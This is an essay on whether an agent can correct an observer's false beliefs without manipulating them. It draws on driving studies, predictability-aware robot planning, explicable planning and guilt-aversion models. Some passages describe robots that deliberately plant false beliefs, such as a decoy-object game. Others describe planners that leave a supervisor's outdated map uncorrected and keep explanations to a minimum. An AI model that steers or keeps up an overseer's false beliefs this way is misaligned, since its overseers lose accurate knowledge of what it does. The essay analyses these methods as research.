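# Can an agent correct another's mistaken beliefs without manipulating them?

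## How one agent's actions change what another believes

An agent sometimes notices that observers have misread its behaviour. For example, a driver who means to turn right comes up to a junction with the left indicator still flashing from an earlier bend, and someone waiting there concludes that the car will go left. The driver could carry on normally, and the turn itself would correct the mistake a few seconds later. The driver could also move early and visibly towards the middle of the road, switch the indicator over, or leave the mistake alone because it happens to be useful. Which of these may the driver do, and would any of them be manipulation?

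Several fields work on parts of this question. Roboticists study how a machine should move so that people nearby can tell what it is about to do. Researchers in automated planning, who write programs that choose sequences of actions, model what a person will infer from watching a plan unfold. Game theorists and logicians have formal tools for beliefs about beliefs, and moral philosophers ask when it is wrong to influence another mind. In all of these settings, an observer watches an agent act and holds beliefs about the agent, some of them possibly false.

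Misreadings like the onlooker's are easy to produce. Sheppard, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-cultural effects on drivers’ use of explicit and implicit communicative cues*, showed 183 student drivers in Britain and Malaysia two-second films of cars and motorcycles nearing a junction. Each film stopped just before the vehicle turned or went straight on, and the students had to say which it would do. In half the films the indicator was misleading. The researchers scored the answers with d′, which measures how well a person tells two outcomes apart, with zero meaning guessing. The average score was 2.57 when the indicator matched the manoeuvre and 1.26 when it did not. British students' scores dropped from 2.71 to 0.62, while Malaysian students' scores dropped only from 2.46 to 1.79.

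Even the British score stayed above zero, because a vehicle provides other evidence. The same researchers separate explicit communication, such as an indicator, a horn or a hand signal, from implicit communication, which is the position, speed and path of the manoeuvre itself. Lee and Sheppard (2016), in *The effect of motion and signalling on drivers’ ability to predict intentions*, had already found that 40 drivers did much better with films (2.30) than with still photographs of the last frame (1.36). Sometimes the misleading cue is part of the car's design. *An Automobile’s Tail Lights* examines Minis built since 2018 whose Union Jack lamps signal a turn with an arrow shape that points the opposite way.

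### Belief as odds

Most formal work treats a belief as a probability and uses Bayes' rule to say how evidence should change it. The rule is easiest to follow in odds. Write R for "the driver means to turn right", L for "the driver means to turn left", and e for something the onlooker sees. Bayes' rule gives P(R | e) = P(e | R) × P(R) / P(e), and the same for L. Dividing one by the other cancels P(e) and leaves:

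P(R | e) / P(L | e) = [P(R) / P(L)] × [P(e | R) / P(e | L)]

The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the driver means to go right divided by its probability if the driver means to go left.

Suppose the onlooker mistakenly starts 70% sure that the driver will turn left and 30% sure of right, so the odds on right are 3 to 7. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) gave a simulated observer of a robot the same mistaken starting point. The car then moves towards the centre line. The onlooker thinks a right-turning driver would do that with probability 0.8 and a left-turning driver with probability 0.2, so the odds on right are multiplied by 4 to become 12 to 7, or about 63%. A second sign of the same strength would raise them to 48 to 7, or 87%, if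 the two signs are independent given the driver's goal. If the car had drifted left instead, and the onlooker thought that half as likely from a right-turning driver as from a left-turning one, the initial odds on right would have fallen to 3 to 14, and confidence in the false belief would have risen from 70% to 82%.

An action changes the onlooker's belief only through the likelihood ratio. If drivers are equally likely to slow down for either turn, a car that slows down gives the onlooker no information about its direction, however striking the braking is. An onlooker who gives "right" a probability of exactly zero will never change that probability, since any number times zero is zero.

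Observers also differ in the likelihoods they use. Sheppard and colleagues cite surveys in which drivers in Canada and the United States used their indicators at around 75% of turns, while Malaysian motorcyclists signalled on about 40% of the occasions when they should have. If an observer starts with even odds that an approaching vehicle will turn, and vehicles going straight on practically never signal, the absence of a signal lowers the chance of a turn to 20% where 75% of turning vehicles signal (a likelihood ratio of 0.25), but only to 37.5% where 40% do (a ratio of 0.6). Someone who learned to drive in one place and watches traffic in the other will reason correctly from the wrong signalling rates. Sheppard and colleagues explain their results similarly, suggesting that people rely on the cues that have served them on the roads they know. The gap between the two countries would probably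 be smaller in real traffic, because their students were mostly novices watching a screen, and the indicators they saw were wrong half the time, which penalised anyone who trusted them.

An observer's actions also don't always reflect their beliefs. When the indicator was misleading, the students leaned towards answering "turn". One explanation the researchers offer is that wrongly expecting a turn means slowing down unnecessarily, while wrongly expecting a vehicle to go straight on can lead to a collision. Someone may therefore answer "turn" out of caution while far from convinced that the vehicle will turn.

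Some planning research represents beliefs without probabilities. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats an observer's belief as the set of all situations that fit what the observer has seen so far. After each new observation, the observer keeps only the situations that some action could have brought about while producing exactly that observation. If the set includes the true situation at the start, and the observer is right about how actions work and what they look like, the true situation always stays in the set. An outright false belief can therefore come only from a starting set that omits the true situation or from a wrong model of the agent.

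### Acting on the world to reach a mind

An agent can change another person's beliefs only indirectly, through physical acts, which include speech and pointing. The act changes the world, the other person perceives the change, and their own mental processes update their beliefs. Gray and Breazeal (2014) built a robot based on this principle, described in *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action*. To change someone's mind, an agent must predict both how its action will change the world and what the observer will see and infer from their position. For example, if a robot puts an object on a table but its hand blocks the observer's view, the observer may not learn that the object is there.

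Their demonstration was a game in which a robot and a human each carry either a toy football or a cylinder to a goal area that the other cannot see. The human wins if the two objects match, and the robot goes first. The robot always played the cylinder. To decide how to carry it, the robot ran a simulated copy of itself through different action sequences faster than real time, tracked what the human would see at each step, and kept the first sequence that produced the beliefs the researchers had set as goals. In one version, it held the football in plain view and the cylinder behind its back. In another, it only hid the cylinder. In a third, it had no goal about beliefs and carried the cylinder openly.

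Each of 113 online participants watched a video of one version and chose an object in response. Of the 41 who saw the decoy football, 31 chose the football and so lost. When the cylinder was hidden and there was no decoy, the 37 answers split almost evenly among the two objects and "no preference". When the cylinder was visible, 31 of 35 participants chose it and won.

Gray and Breazeal then showed the decoy group the same scene from an angle that revealed both of the robot's hands. This time 18 people chose the cylinder, 8 chose the football, and 15 had no preference. Several explained that the robot was hiding the cylinder and must therefore mean to play it. Others noted only that it was holding two objects, and three suspected a further trick. They had all seen the same film, but what an observer concludes from an agent's actions depends on what the observer thinks the agent is trying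 to do.

An agent in plain view cannot avoid influencing what an observer believes. The observer also sees when the agent carries on as before, and an observer who sees nothing new will usually keep believing what their last clear view suggested. The robot's model of people includes this habit by assuming that they believe an object out of sight is still where they last saw it.

### Beliefs about beliefs, and two kinds of expectation

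To act deliberately on the onlooker's mistake, the driver needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. A driver who has not noticed the flashing indicator has no reason to think the onlooker is wrong, and so cannot deliberately correct the error or exploit it. Second-order beliefs can also be false. The onlooker may have already discounted the indicator, in which case the driver's gesture towards the right may cause confusion where there was none.

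Gray and Breazeal's robot keeps a separate model of the world for each person nearby and updates it only with what that person could have seen. Each model also contains models of the other agents. The researchers stopped the nesting at two levels, which is enough for a goal such as getting a person to see that the robot knows something. It matters which of these models the robot is trying to change, because getting Ann to believe that the road is clear is a different task from getting Bob to believe that Ann believes it.

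Expecting an agent to do something can mean predicting that it will or thinking that it should. Seeing what agents do can change an observer's predictions without changing the observer's view of what they should do. Under Rule 103 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, British road users should check that a signal is not misleading before they give it and should cancel it after use. An onlooker who has watched a hundred drivers forget to cancel their signals will stop predicting that the next one will remember, but can still think that every one of them should have.

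Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) survey planning research on behaviour that observers can interpret. In *Explicability?*, they draw a related distinction between what a person wants a robot to do and what the person expects it to do. Their example is a household robot that does not vacuum while elderly residents sleep. The residents may dislike the noise, or they may not expect anyone to have designed a robot that cleans at night. Chakraborti and colleagues warn that experiments can easily confuse the two, since people who are asked to mark a robot's behaviour as expected may mark what they would have liked. Wanting an agent to do something also differs from thinking that it ought to. From here on, "expectation" alone means a prediction, and "normative expectation" means a view about what the agent ought to do.

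### What counts as a correction

Correcting the onlooker's mistake can mean three things. The onlooker may come to predict the agent's behaviour accurately, expecting the car to brake and stop at the line, but still think it will go left afterwards. The onlooker may come to hold a true belief about the agent's goal or motive, such as that the driver means to turn right. Or the driver may make the false belief true by giving up on the right turn and going left.

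Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan may be entirely predictable to an observer who is wrong about the agent's goal, since the agent can satisfy the goal the observer has in mind while really pursuing another. Conversely, an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict the route, because several routes look equally sensible.

If the driver gives in and turns left, the onlooker's prediction that the car will turn left comes true, and anyone scoring the onlooker's forecasts would record a success. But the onlooker has learned nothing and still falsely believes that the driver meant to go left all along.

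### Two uses of "manipulation", and four courses of action

Technical papers often use the word "manipulation" without implying blame. Gray and Breazeal use "mental state manipulation" for any deliberate change to what someone believes, and they stress that the mechanism would work equally well for a cooperative robot. In moral philosophy, however, calling an act manipulative is normally a criticism, although philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong.

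Technical papers also differ in what they call manipulation. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) models a robot that makes recommendations to a human teammate, and it treats the robot's "manipulating behavior" as something to correct. It does this by adding a reward for gaining the person's trust, which mostly works if the two will interact several times but fails at some sites if they will interact only once. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022) describes a robot that selects actions to keep a person as unsure as possible about, for instance, whether it wants to avoid a collision, and calls this "influence". *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) criticizes methods of this general kind for deliberately making robots unpredictable to force compliance, which erodes trust.

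A reader cannot tell from the word "manipulation" alone whether an author is describing a mechanism or objecting to it. Below, "steering a belief" is a neutral term for any action that changes what the observer believes. "Manipulation" means steering that is wrongful or defective according to some stated account, and "deception" means intentionally causing or sustaining a false belief.

An agent can respond to an observer's mistaken belief in four ways. It can act predictably, doing roughly what the observer expects and letting the observer learn the truth along the way. It can show the truth by choosing movements that make the observer's belief more accurate, as *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) proposes for robots. It can tell the observer what is wrong, in words or by an agreed signal such as an indicator. Or it can lead the observer to believe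 whatever serves the agent's own ends, whether true or false.

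## Acting predictably and letting the correction follow

The driver with the stray indicator could drive on normally and let the right turn correct the onlooker. Chiva Gil and colleagues, roboticists from Delft and Oxford, built a motion planner that handles an observer's mistake in much the same way. It estimates how others expect the robot to move, penalizes movement that differs from this, and otherwise steers the robot toward its own goal. When an observer is wrong about that goal, the researchers write, the robot ends up "gently guiding the observer toward the correct belief".

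The planner was designed for a coordination problem. Many robots that move among people and other robots first predict where everyone else will go and then plan a path around those predictions. This takes much less computation than planning everyone's movements together, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of agents grows. But the other agents also predict the robot's path and plan around it. If the robot swerves unexpectedly, they change their plans, and its predictions about them turn out to be wrong. Chiva Gil and colleagues therefore have the robot run its prediction model on its own recent movements and treat the output as an estimate of what the others expect it to do.

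### The case for leaving the observer's beliefs alone

The paper does not discuss manipulation, and its only ethical comment is to call the robot's behaviour "pro-social". But its design supports a good argument that acting predictably is an innocent way to deal with someone's mistake. The planner's cost function, which scores the robot's possible plans, includes nothing about what the observer will believe afterwards. The planner also holds the observer's prediction fixed while it compares plans, which is why Chiva Gil and colleagues, in a longer thesis version from January 2025, call the approach "passive". A movement therefore scores no better for misleading or informing the observer. If the observer's belief changes, it is because they saw the robot move as its task required.

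Acting predictably also demands less of the robot than deliberately signaling its goal, which requires a model of how the observer draws conclusions from movement and works only if the observer understands the signal. To avoid surprising anyone, the robot only needs a forecast of its own movement. Chiva Gil and colleagues argue that their planner therefore needs less computation and is more dependable in situations where a robot may be unable to convey its intentions.

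A gradual correction may also be better for the observer than a fast one, as long as the mistaken belief is eventually corrected. Someone at the junction may already have started to cross because they expect the car to go left, and an abrupt right turn could catch them in the road. The thesis describes surprising movements as having a "social cost" because they can force other agents to replan.

The researchers do not always describe the approach as this hands-off. In the thesis, they also say that a socially aware agent should plan to influence predictions about itself, and they test a planner that anticipates how the observer will update. In the main version, though, the robot only avoids surprising the observer, and whether the observer learns the truth depends on how heavily the cost function penalises surprise.

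### Putting a price on surprise

Chiva Gil and colleagues derive their cost function from free energy, a quantity that they borrow from statistical physics by way of control theory. Write x for a trajectory the robot might follow, S(x) for what that trajectory would cost the robot, P for the range of trajectories that others expect, and λ for a positive number. The free energy of the prediction is:

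F = −λ log E_P[exp(−S(x)/λ)]

E_P is the average over trajectories drawn from P. The exponential gives low-cost trajectories more weight than high-cost ones, and the logarithm and the factor −λ turn the result back into a cost. For example, suppose others think two trajectories are equally likely, one with a cost of 1 to the robot and the other with a cost of 3. At λ = 1, the free energy is about 1.57. It approaches the lower cost, 1, as λ shrinks and the ordinary average, 2, as λ grows. A low free energy means that what others expect the robot to do would suit it well.

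The robot does not choose P, however. It chooses a plan, Q, which Chiva Gil and colleagues represent as a narrow bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around each planned position. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability densities of the prediction and the plan. Weighting each trajectory by p(x)/q(x) turns an average over P into an average over Q:

F = −λ log E_Q[exp(−S(x)/λ) × p(x)/q(x)]

The next step uses Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is always at least as large as the average of the logs. Multiplying by −λ reverses the direction of the inequality:

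F ≤ −λ E_Q[−S(x)/λ + log(p(x)/q(x))]

Multiplying out the bracket leaves two terms:

F ≤ E_Q[S(x)] + λ KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the cost the robot expects from carrying out its plan. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over the trajectories in the plan. It is zero when plan and prediction match and large when the plan sends the robot to places the observer thought unlikely. The predictability weight λ sets how much progress the robot will give up to avoid a given amount of surprise.

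The robot then picks the plan that minimizes the right-hand side. While the prediction stays fixed, F is fixed too, so no plan can lower it. The derivation therefore gives a reason to find this cost function natural, but it does not show that a robot ought to use it, and it leaves the designer to choose λ. In the researchers' ideal case, the robot's best trajectory is also the one everyone expects, so there is no trade-off.

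A working planner adds up these costs over the next K steps:

J = Σ [J_k(x_k, u_k) + γ^k λ KL(q(x_k) ‖ p(x_k))], for k from 0 to K

Here x_k is the planned position at step k and u_k is the control command, such as steering or acceleration. J_k is the task cost, which in the open-space experiments is a weighted sum of the squared distance to the goal and the squared size of the command. The discount γ gives more weight to surprise in the near future, because observers will revise their predictions about later steps anyway. With γ = 0.6, the value in the two-goal experiment below, a surprise five steps ahead counts about 8% as much as an immediate one. The robot carries out the beginning of its plan, observes what happened, and plans again.

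If plan and prediction are both single bell curves of fixed width, the KL term depends on the plan only through the squared gap between their centres, divided by twice the variance of the prediction. Going twice as far from the expected position therefore costs four times as much. A vague prediction, with a large variance, is cheap to depart from, while a confident one is expensive. (The divergence is not symmetric, and the paper reverses the order of q and p when it explains how to estimate the term by sampling. The squared gap appears in both versions, but in the reversed one it is divided by the variance of the plan.)

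### The two-goal experiment

In one experiment, a simulated robot starts at (0, 0) and has to reach goal B at (20, −10). The simulated observer mistakenly favours goal A at (20, 10), starting with 70% belief in A and 30% in B. It makes a forecast for each goal, assuming that the robot would travel towards it at constant velocity. Its prediction is a mixture of the two forecasts, weighted by its current beliefs. After every movement, the observer updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the two forecasts as likelihoods.

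Chiva Gil and colleagues ran the experiment with different values of λ. The observer's belief moved towards B more slowly at higher values. At λ = 20 and λ = 40, the robot's movements reinforced the observer's false belief in A. This made heading for B more surprising, and so more heavily penalised, at the next step, and the robot failed to reach its goal. The researchers report this failure as a guide to setting λ, and warn that a robot may behave unpredictably if λ is too low.

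The robot corrected the observer by pursuing B. The predictability term held this correction back by pulling the robot towards the path the observer expected, which mostly led to A. Chiva Gil and colleagues describe the robot as gently guiding the observer to the truth. That guidance comes from the task cost, and it is gentle because the predictability term works against it. If the robot had no task and only minimised surprise, it would confirm whatever the observer already thought more likely.

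### A one-step illustration

A simplified, one-step version of the experiment, which is not in the paper, shows how the two terms compete. Let y be the robot's sideways position after the step. The predicted position is +1 under the wrong goal and −1 under the true goal, both with a variance of 1. The robot's task cost is (y + 1)²/2, which is zero at −1 and rises with distance from that point.

The observer's overall prediction mixes the two forecasts in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. To keep the algebra short, replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. The mean is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The variance is 1.84, of which 1 comes from the width of each forecast and 0.84 from the distance between them. Leaving out constants, the robot's total cost is:

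J(y) = (y + 1)²/2 + λ(y − 0.4)²/(2 × 1.84)

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

(y + 1) + λ(y − 0.4)/1.84 = 0, which gives y = (0.4λ − 1.84)/(λ + 1.84)

The observer then updates on the robot's position. The likelihood ratio for the true goal is exp(−2y), and the starting odds are 3 to 7.

| Predictability weight λ | Position y | Likelihood ratio for the true goal | Belief in the true goal (from 0.30) |
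|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 7.39 | 0.76 |
| 1 | −0.51 | 2.76 | 0.54 |
| 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

The observer's belief moves towards the truth only if y is negative. At y = 0, the task cost pulls the robot towards the true goal with a strength of 1, and the predictability term pulls it the other way with a strength of 0.4λ/1.84. The two pulls are equal when λ = 1.84/0.4 = 4.6. The robot's movement corrects the false belief when λ is below 4.6 and strengthens it when λ is above 4.6. The exact threshold depends on the simplification, and it falls to 2.5 if the calculation keeps the original mixture and shrinks the plan to a single point.

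The threshold also falls as the observer becomes more confident in the wrong goal. If b is that confidence and m = 2b − 1 is the mean of the prediction, the threshold is (2 − m²)/m. It is 9.8 for an observer who is 60% sure of the wrong goal and 1.7 for one who is 90% sure. The robot therefore needs a lower predictability weight λ to correct a confident mistake at all, and a designer who sets λ in situations where observers are mostly right may set it too high for someone who is confident in the wrong goal.

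The failure in the experiment could build up over repeated steps. At λ = 20, the first step lowers the observer's belief in the true goal from 0.30 to 0.20. This lowers the threshold from 4.6 to 2.7, and a second step lowers the belief to 0.08. At λ = 1, a second step raises the belief from 0.54 to 0.83. Once the observer thinks the true goal is more likely than the wrong one, the expected position is on the true goal's side, and even a robot that cared only about being predictable would continue the correction.

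Chiva Gil and colleagues suggest two ways to improve on a fixed λ in future work. One is to vary λ during the interaction, giving predictability more weight when safety is at stake. The other is to make the robot as predictable as possible without letting its task performance fall below a set level. In the illustration, the second idea would prevent the false belief from growing. The task cost at y = 0 is 0.5, so any cap on it below 0.5 keeps the robot on the true side, however confident the mistaken observer is. With a cap of 0.3, the robot would move to about −0.23 and the observer's belief in the true goal would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. Raising λ at dangerous moments could still strengthen a false belief that the observer holds then.

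### Coordination between robots

Predictability has benefits that the two-goal experiment cannot show, because its observer only watches. In a second set of simulations, each robot starts at a corner of a square and has to reach the opposite corner. The robots cross smoothly if they all pass each other on the same side, but nothing in the task favours left over right. The prediction model slightly favours one side, so robots that avoid surprising each other all tend to pass on that side. Chiva Gil and colleagues call this a "soft social convention".

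Their main measure was planning effort, which is how much a robot's plan changes on average from one moment to the next. A robot that anticipates the others well has little to revise. Over 50 runs at each setting, planning effort fell from 2.12 at λ = 0 to 0.52 at λ = 2.5 and 0.50 at λ = 5. In the version they presented at a conference on autonomous agents in May 2025, Chiva Gil and colleagues also report that between λ = 0 and λ = 5, planning effort fell from 0.88 to 0.19 in an asymmetrical swap and from 0.97 to 0.31 in a double crossing. The robots broke a safety constraint once or twice per task at λ = 0 and never at the higher settings.

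These simulations do not show the computational savings that partly motivated the method. Their prediction model solved the joint game between all the robots, which is the kind of calculation the planner was supposed to avoid. According to the thesis, it averaged a quarter of a second with only four agents and did not reliably run in real time.

The traffic simulations used a prediction model learned from data instead. Two cars met at a T-junction or where two lanes merged, and the researchers ran each scene 30 times with slightly different starting positions and speeds. Without the predictability term, the cars deadlocked in 30% of runs at the T-junction and 73.3% at the merge. At λ = 2.5 and λ = 5, they never deadlocked in either scene. The researchers explain that when both cars hesitate, their hesitation affects the predictions about them, which encourages further hesitation. Cars that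 stick close to the prediction settle early on who goes first.

The thesis repeats the test with a different planner. Deadlocks at the T-junction fell from 63.3% at λ = 0 to 10% at λ = 2.5 and zero at λ = 5. At the merge, they fell from 86.6% at λ = 0 to zero at both higher values. The reduction does not seem to depend on a particular planner.

Planning effort got worse, rising from 1.37 at λ = 0 to 2.51 at λ = 5 at the T-junction, and from 2.08 to 3.32 at the merge. The prediction model did not always follow the shape of the road, so the cars had to keep correcting small deviations from their lane. Part of the rise may also come from the deadlocks disappearing, since a stationary car has little reason to revise its plan.

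At the merge, the joining car consistently gave way, as human drivers usually do, although the planning problem allowed either car to go first. Chiva Gil and colleagues take this as a sign that a predictable robot picks up social norms from its prediction model. In the thesis they compare the model to a manual for how an agent is supposed to behave. But a model trained on traffic only predicts what drivers do. If most drivers left their indicators flashing after a bend, a car that chose its signals the same way would leave its own flashing too.

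The coordination results are good evidence that predictability helps agents who need to agree but have little preference about what they agree on. If others expect a car to give way, it can fulfill their prediction and lose little by doing so. But the robot in the two-goal experiment cannot make the observer's belief true without abandoning its task, so a benefit that comes from fulfilling predictions does not apply to the robot.

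### Recorded human drivers

Chiva Gil and colleagues also tested the planner on scenes of recorded road traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their simulated car replaced a human driver, while the vehicles around it replayed their recorded movements. They ran four scenes 30 times at each of three predictability weights.

| Scene | Collisions at λ = 0 | Collisions at λ = 75 | Collisions at λ = 120 | Metres travelled at λ = 0, 75 and 120 |
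|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 43.3% | 0% | 0% | 74.5, 68.4, 55.8 |
| Crossing 2 | 86.6% | 0% | 23.3% | 75.8, 55.4, 37.5 |
| Intersection | 26.6% | 0% | 0% | 69.7, 72.7, 71.9 |
| Emergency | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 61.4, 68.9, 60.1 |

The middle setting removed every collision. The researchers think this is because the car's own forecasts were less accurate without the predictability term. The prediction model had learned from human driving, and the car was then moving in ways unlike anything in the model's training data. The model might, for example, wrongly forecast that another vehicle would give way, and the car would press on and hit it. As evidence, they report that the car's path was closer to the human driver's when it gave weight to predictability. In the second crossing, the average gap between the paths shrank from 12.7 metres at λ = 0 to 4.6 metres at λ = 75.

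In that same crossing, collisions happened again in 7 of the 30 runs at the highest setting. The average gap to the human path was even smaller, at 2.9 metres, but the distance travelled varied much more between runs than at λ = 75. Chiva Gil and colleagues do not discuss this exception. One possible reason is that the car sometimes went too slowly and stayed in the path of vehicles that could not brake for it, but the published averages are not enough to confirm this.

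The recorded vehicles could not respond to the car, so the car could not surprise or correct their drivers. The fall in collisions must have come entirely from the car's better forecasts and more human-like driving. We therefore can't learn from this result whether predictable behaviour helps people who hold a false belief.

The values of λ are also hard to compare across experiments. A weight of 20 was enough to make the robot fail in the two-goal task, while the Waymo car worked best at 75. The effect of λ depends on the size of the task costs and on the prediction model, so the researchers recommend finding a suitable value by trial for each combination. For the same reason, the threshold of 4.6 in the illustration can't be used to set λ for a real robot.

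### What the observer in the model leaves out

The two-goal observer was a program that applied Bayes' rule perfectly. It used the same forecasts that the robot used to estimate the observer's expectations, so the robot knew exactly how the observer was mistaken. A real onlooker may interpret the same movement differently. If the robot is wrong about what the onlooker expects, it could surprise them even when its cost function registers no surprise.

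Chiva Gil and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes agents can approximate each other's expectations, which often means sharing a prediction model. They suggest that vehicles in a warehouse could share one, as could self-driving cars if manufacturers agreed on an industry standard. Neither arrangement would cover interactions with pedestrians. One aim of the thesis is to find out how well the method works when an agent has only an approximate or degraded copy of others' model, but none of the experiments deliberately gives the robot such a copy.

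None of the experiments measured what a person believed, but earlier work on a related idea did measure people's predictions. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (2018), a robot chooses the first few actions of its plan so that an observer can work out the rest. A large online experiment found that people predicted the robot's sequence of actions significantly better when it planned this way. An in-person study found that people and the robot also worked together better than when the robot took the most efficient plan, though the human took part in the physical work only through a remotely operated avatar.

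People can become better at predicting a robot that plans with their predictions in mind. But when the same paper extends its definition to motion, the observer already knows the robot's goal and only has to infer the route. An experiment to test the claim about gentle guidance would need to give people a false belief about the goal, show them robots that weight predictability differently, and ask them as they watch where they think each robot is going.

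## Meeting an expectation that is false

When predictability was weighted heavily, the robot in the two-goal experiment never reached its goal because it stayed close to what a mistaken observer expected. Someone could reply that the robot behaved well, because people plan around what they expect others to do. Perhaps an agent should therefore do what others expect, at least when doing otherwise would alarm them or let them down. On this view, the driver whose left indicator is on by mistake should turn left.

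Researchers in planning and economics have developed versions of this view in detail. Planning researchers design robots that choose plans people will find sensible, and economists study people who dislike giving others less than the recipients expect. In both cases, an agent has reasons to act as though a false expectation were true.

### Explicable planning

Explicable planning uses two models. The robot's own model, M_R, contains its starting situation, its goal and the actions it can take, with their effects and costs. The human's model of the robot, M_h, contains what the human believes about these things. The two differ if, for example, the human has an old map or has not heard about a software update. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan that works in M. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability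 and Explanations*, give two conditions for an explicable plan:

1. π reaches the goal in M_R.
2. C(π, M_h) ≈ C*(M_h).

The first condition means that the robot can actually carry out the plan. The second means that, in the human's model, the plan's cost is close to that of the plan the human expects. This assumes that people expect the lowest-cost plan they can think of. Neither condition requires M_h to be true.

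For example, suppose a supervisor sends a robot from a loading bay to a storeroom. The northern corridor takes 4 units of effort and the southern corridor takes 6. The supervisor's map shows rubble blocking the northern corridor, but the robot knows that a crew cleared it yesterday. In the supervisor's model, the northern route fails, which counts as infinite effort, so the southern route is the best plan and the only explicable one. The robot takes it, using 2 more units of effort than it needed to, and arrives as the supervisor predicted.

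The trip may also make her more confident in her mistake. Suppose she starts out 80% sure that the northern corridor is blocked. She thinks a robot would always go south if it knew the corridor was blocked, but only one time in ten if it knew the corridor was open. Seeing the robot go south multiplies her odds on "blocked" by 10, from 4:1 to 40:1, which makes her about 98% sure.

This effect is close to what the method aims for. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* derives explicable planning from a more general problem, in which a Bayesian observer weighs her current model of the robot against the possibility that she does not understand the robot at all. Under certain assumptions about how she judges plans, the most explicable behaviour is whatever makes her most confident in her current model, even if that model is false.

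Whether this is deception depends on the robot's reason for acting, although the supervisor would see the same trip whatever the reason. If the robot goes south so that she will keep believing the rubble is there, it is intentionally maintaining her false belief. If it goes south only to avoid alarming her, her mistake persists as a side effect.

### Conforming or explaining

One argument for explicable planning is that explanations take bandwidth and time, which may be scarce. Chakraborti and colleagues give the examples of a Mars rover and a robot in a collapsed building, both of which may have little bandwidth for explaining themselves. A human commander directing a whole rescue may also have no time to hear about every blocked door.

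Another reason to meet a false expectation is that unfamiliar behaviour can frighten people. If a software update lets a robot perform complex new manoeuvres, the robot could introduce a few of them and otherwise keep to the old behaviour the user expects until the user catches up. But meeting a false expectation can also be unsafe, since the human may expect a plan that breaks a safety constraint they don't know about.

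Chakraborti and colleagues therefore let the robot combine conforming with explaining, by correcting parts of the human's model. The robot looks for a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimise:

|E| + α × |C(π, M_R) − C*(M_R)|

The plan must also be optimal in the human's corrected model. |E| is the number of corrections, and the second term measures how much worse the plan is for the robot than its own best plan. α sets how much weight that difference gets. In the storeroom example, going south silently scores 2α and going north with one correction scores 1, so the robot tells the supervisor about the cleared corridor only if α is greater than 0.5.

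This formula does not reward the robot for leaving the human with a true belief. It counts corrections only as a penalty, so the robot makes as few as its plan allows. If the supervisor also wrongly believes that a lift is broken, and the lift does not affect the route, the robot does not correct that belief.

The researchers demonstrated the method with a robot searching a damaged building. The commander's map was out of date, and the route the commander expected was blocked. At low α, the robot cleared some rubble to follow a route close to the expected one and reported only the blockage. At higher α, it took its own best route and also reported two passages that had opened up. A commander who heard only the first report would not know about those passages and might send rescuers the long way round, and the formula includes no penalty for that outcome.

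In a study with 27 participants, people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. They lost points for wrong answers and fewer points for each explanation they requested. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, while fully explicable plans had an average cost of 16 and came with no corrections. A compromise had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable, but they still asked about a third of the time, which the researchers attribute to the effort of checking a plan and to scoring that encouraged caution. Participants who accepted an explicable plan without asking kept the outdated map.

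For tasks that a robot repeats often, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also suggests redesigning the environment so that the plans people expect become practical. In an extreme case, the owner of the storeroom could put a barrier across the northern corridor. This would make the supervisor's map right about the corridor, but it would add 2 units to every trip.

### Guilt aversion

An explicable robot follows an expectation to avoid looking strange. People may also do so to avoid disappointing someone. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) modelled this motive, which economists call guilt aversion. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple form of their model to train software agents. For a person called Ines who shares money with a person called Jack, it is:

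U = m_I − θ × max(0, b − m_J)

Here m_I is what Ines keeps, m_J is what Jack receives, and b is what Ines believes Jack expects to receive, which is a second-order belief. The guilt sensitivity θ is how much Ines loses for each unit by which Jack's share falls short of b. She loses nothing for giving him more than b. *Facing expectations* (Heintz, Celse and colleagues, 2015) explains that in the full model, Ines also loses nothing for any disappointment she could not have prevented.

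Suppose Ines has 10 to divide and θ is 1.5.

| Ines gives | Her utility if she believes Jack expects 5 | Her utility if she believes Jack expects 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |

If Ines believes that Jack expects 5, she does best by giving 5. Each unit she holds back gains her 1 but loses her 1.5 through guilt. If θ were below 1, she would give nothing.

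Jack's forecast comes true, but he may wrongly conclude that Ines likes equal shares, when she would have given him 2 if she had thought he expected 2. A person who likes equal shares and a guilt-averse person who thinks he expects 5 would both give him 5, so he cannot tell from the gift which kind of person Ines is. His mistake would show only if Ines came to believe that he expected a different amount.

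Ines may also be mistaken about what Jack expects. If he expects 2 but she believes he expects 5, she still gives 5. Jack is pleasantly surprised, and unless he tells her so, she has no reason to revise her belief.

Guilt aversion also gives Ines a reason to change what Jack expects. If she can talk his expectation down to 2, she gives 2, keeps 8 and feels no guilt. She gains 3, so she has reason to spend up to 3 on persuading him. She could truthfully tell Jack that her rent is due, or she could lie and say that she has only 4 to divide. In the model, her choice of method affects her utility only through what she ends up believing he expects. Jack has the opposite incentive. If he convinces Ines that he expects 8, the model predicts that she will give him 8.

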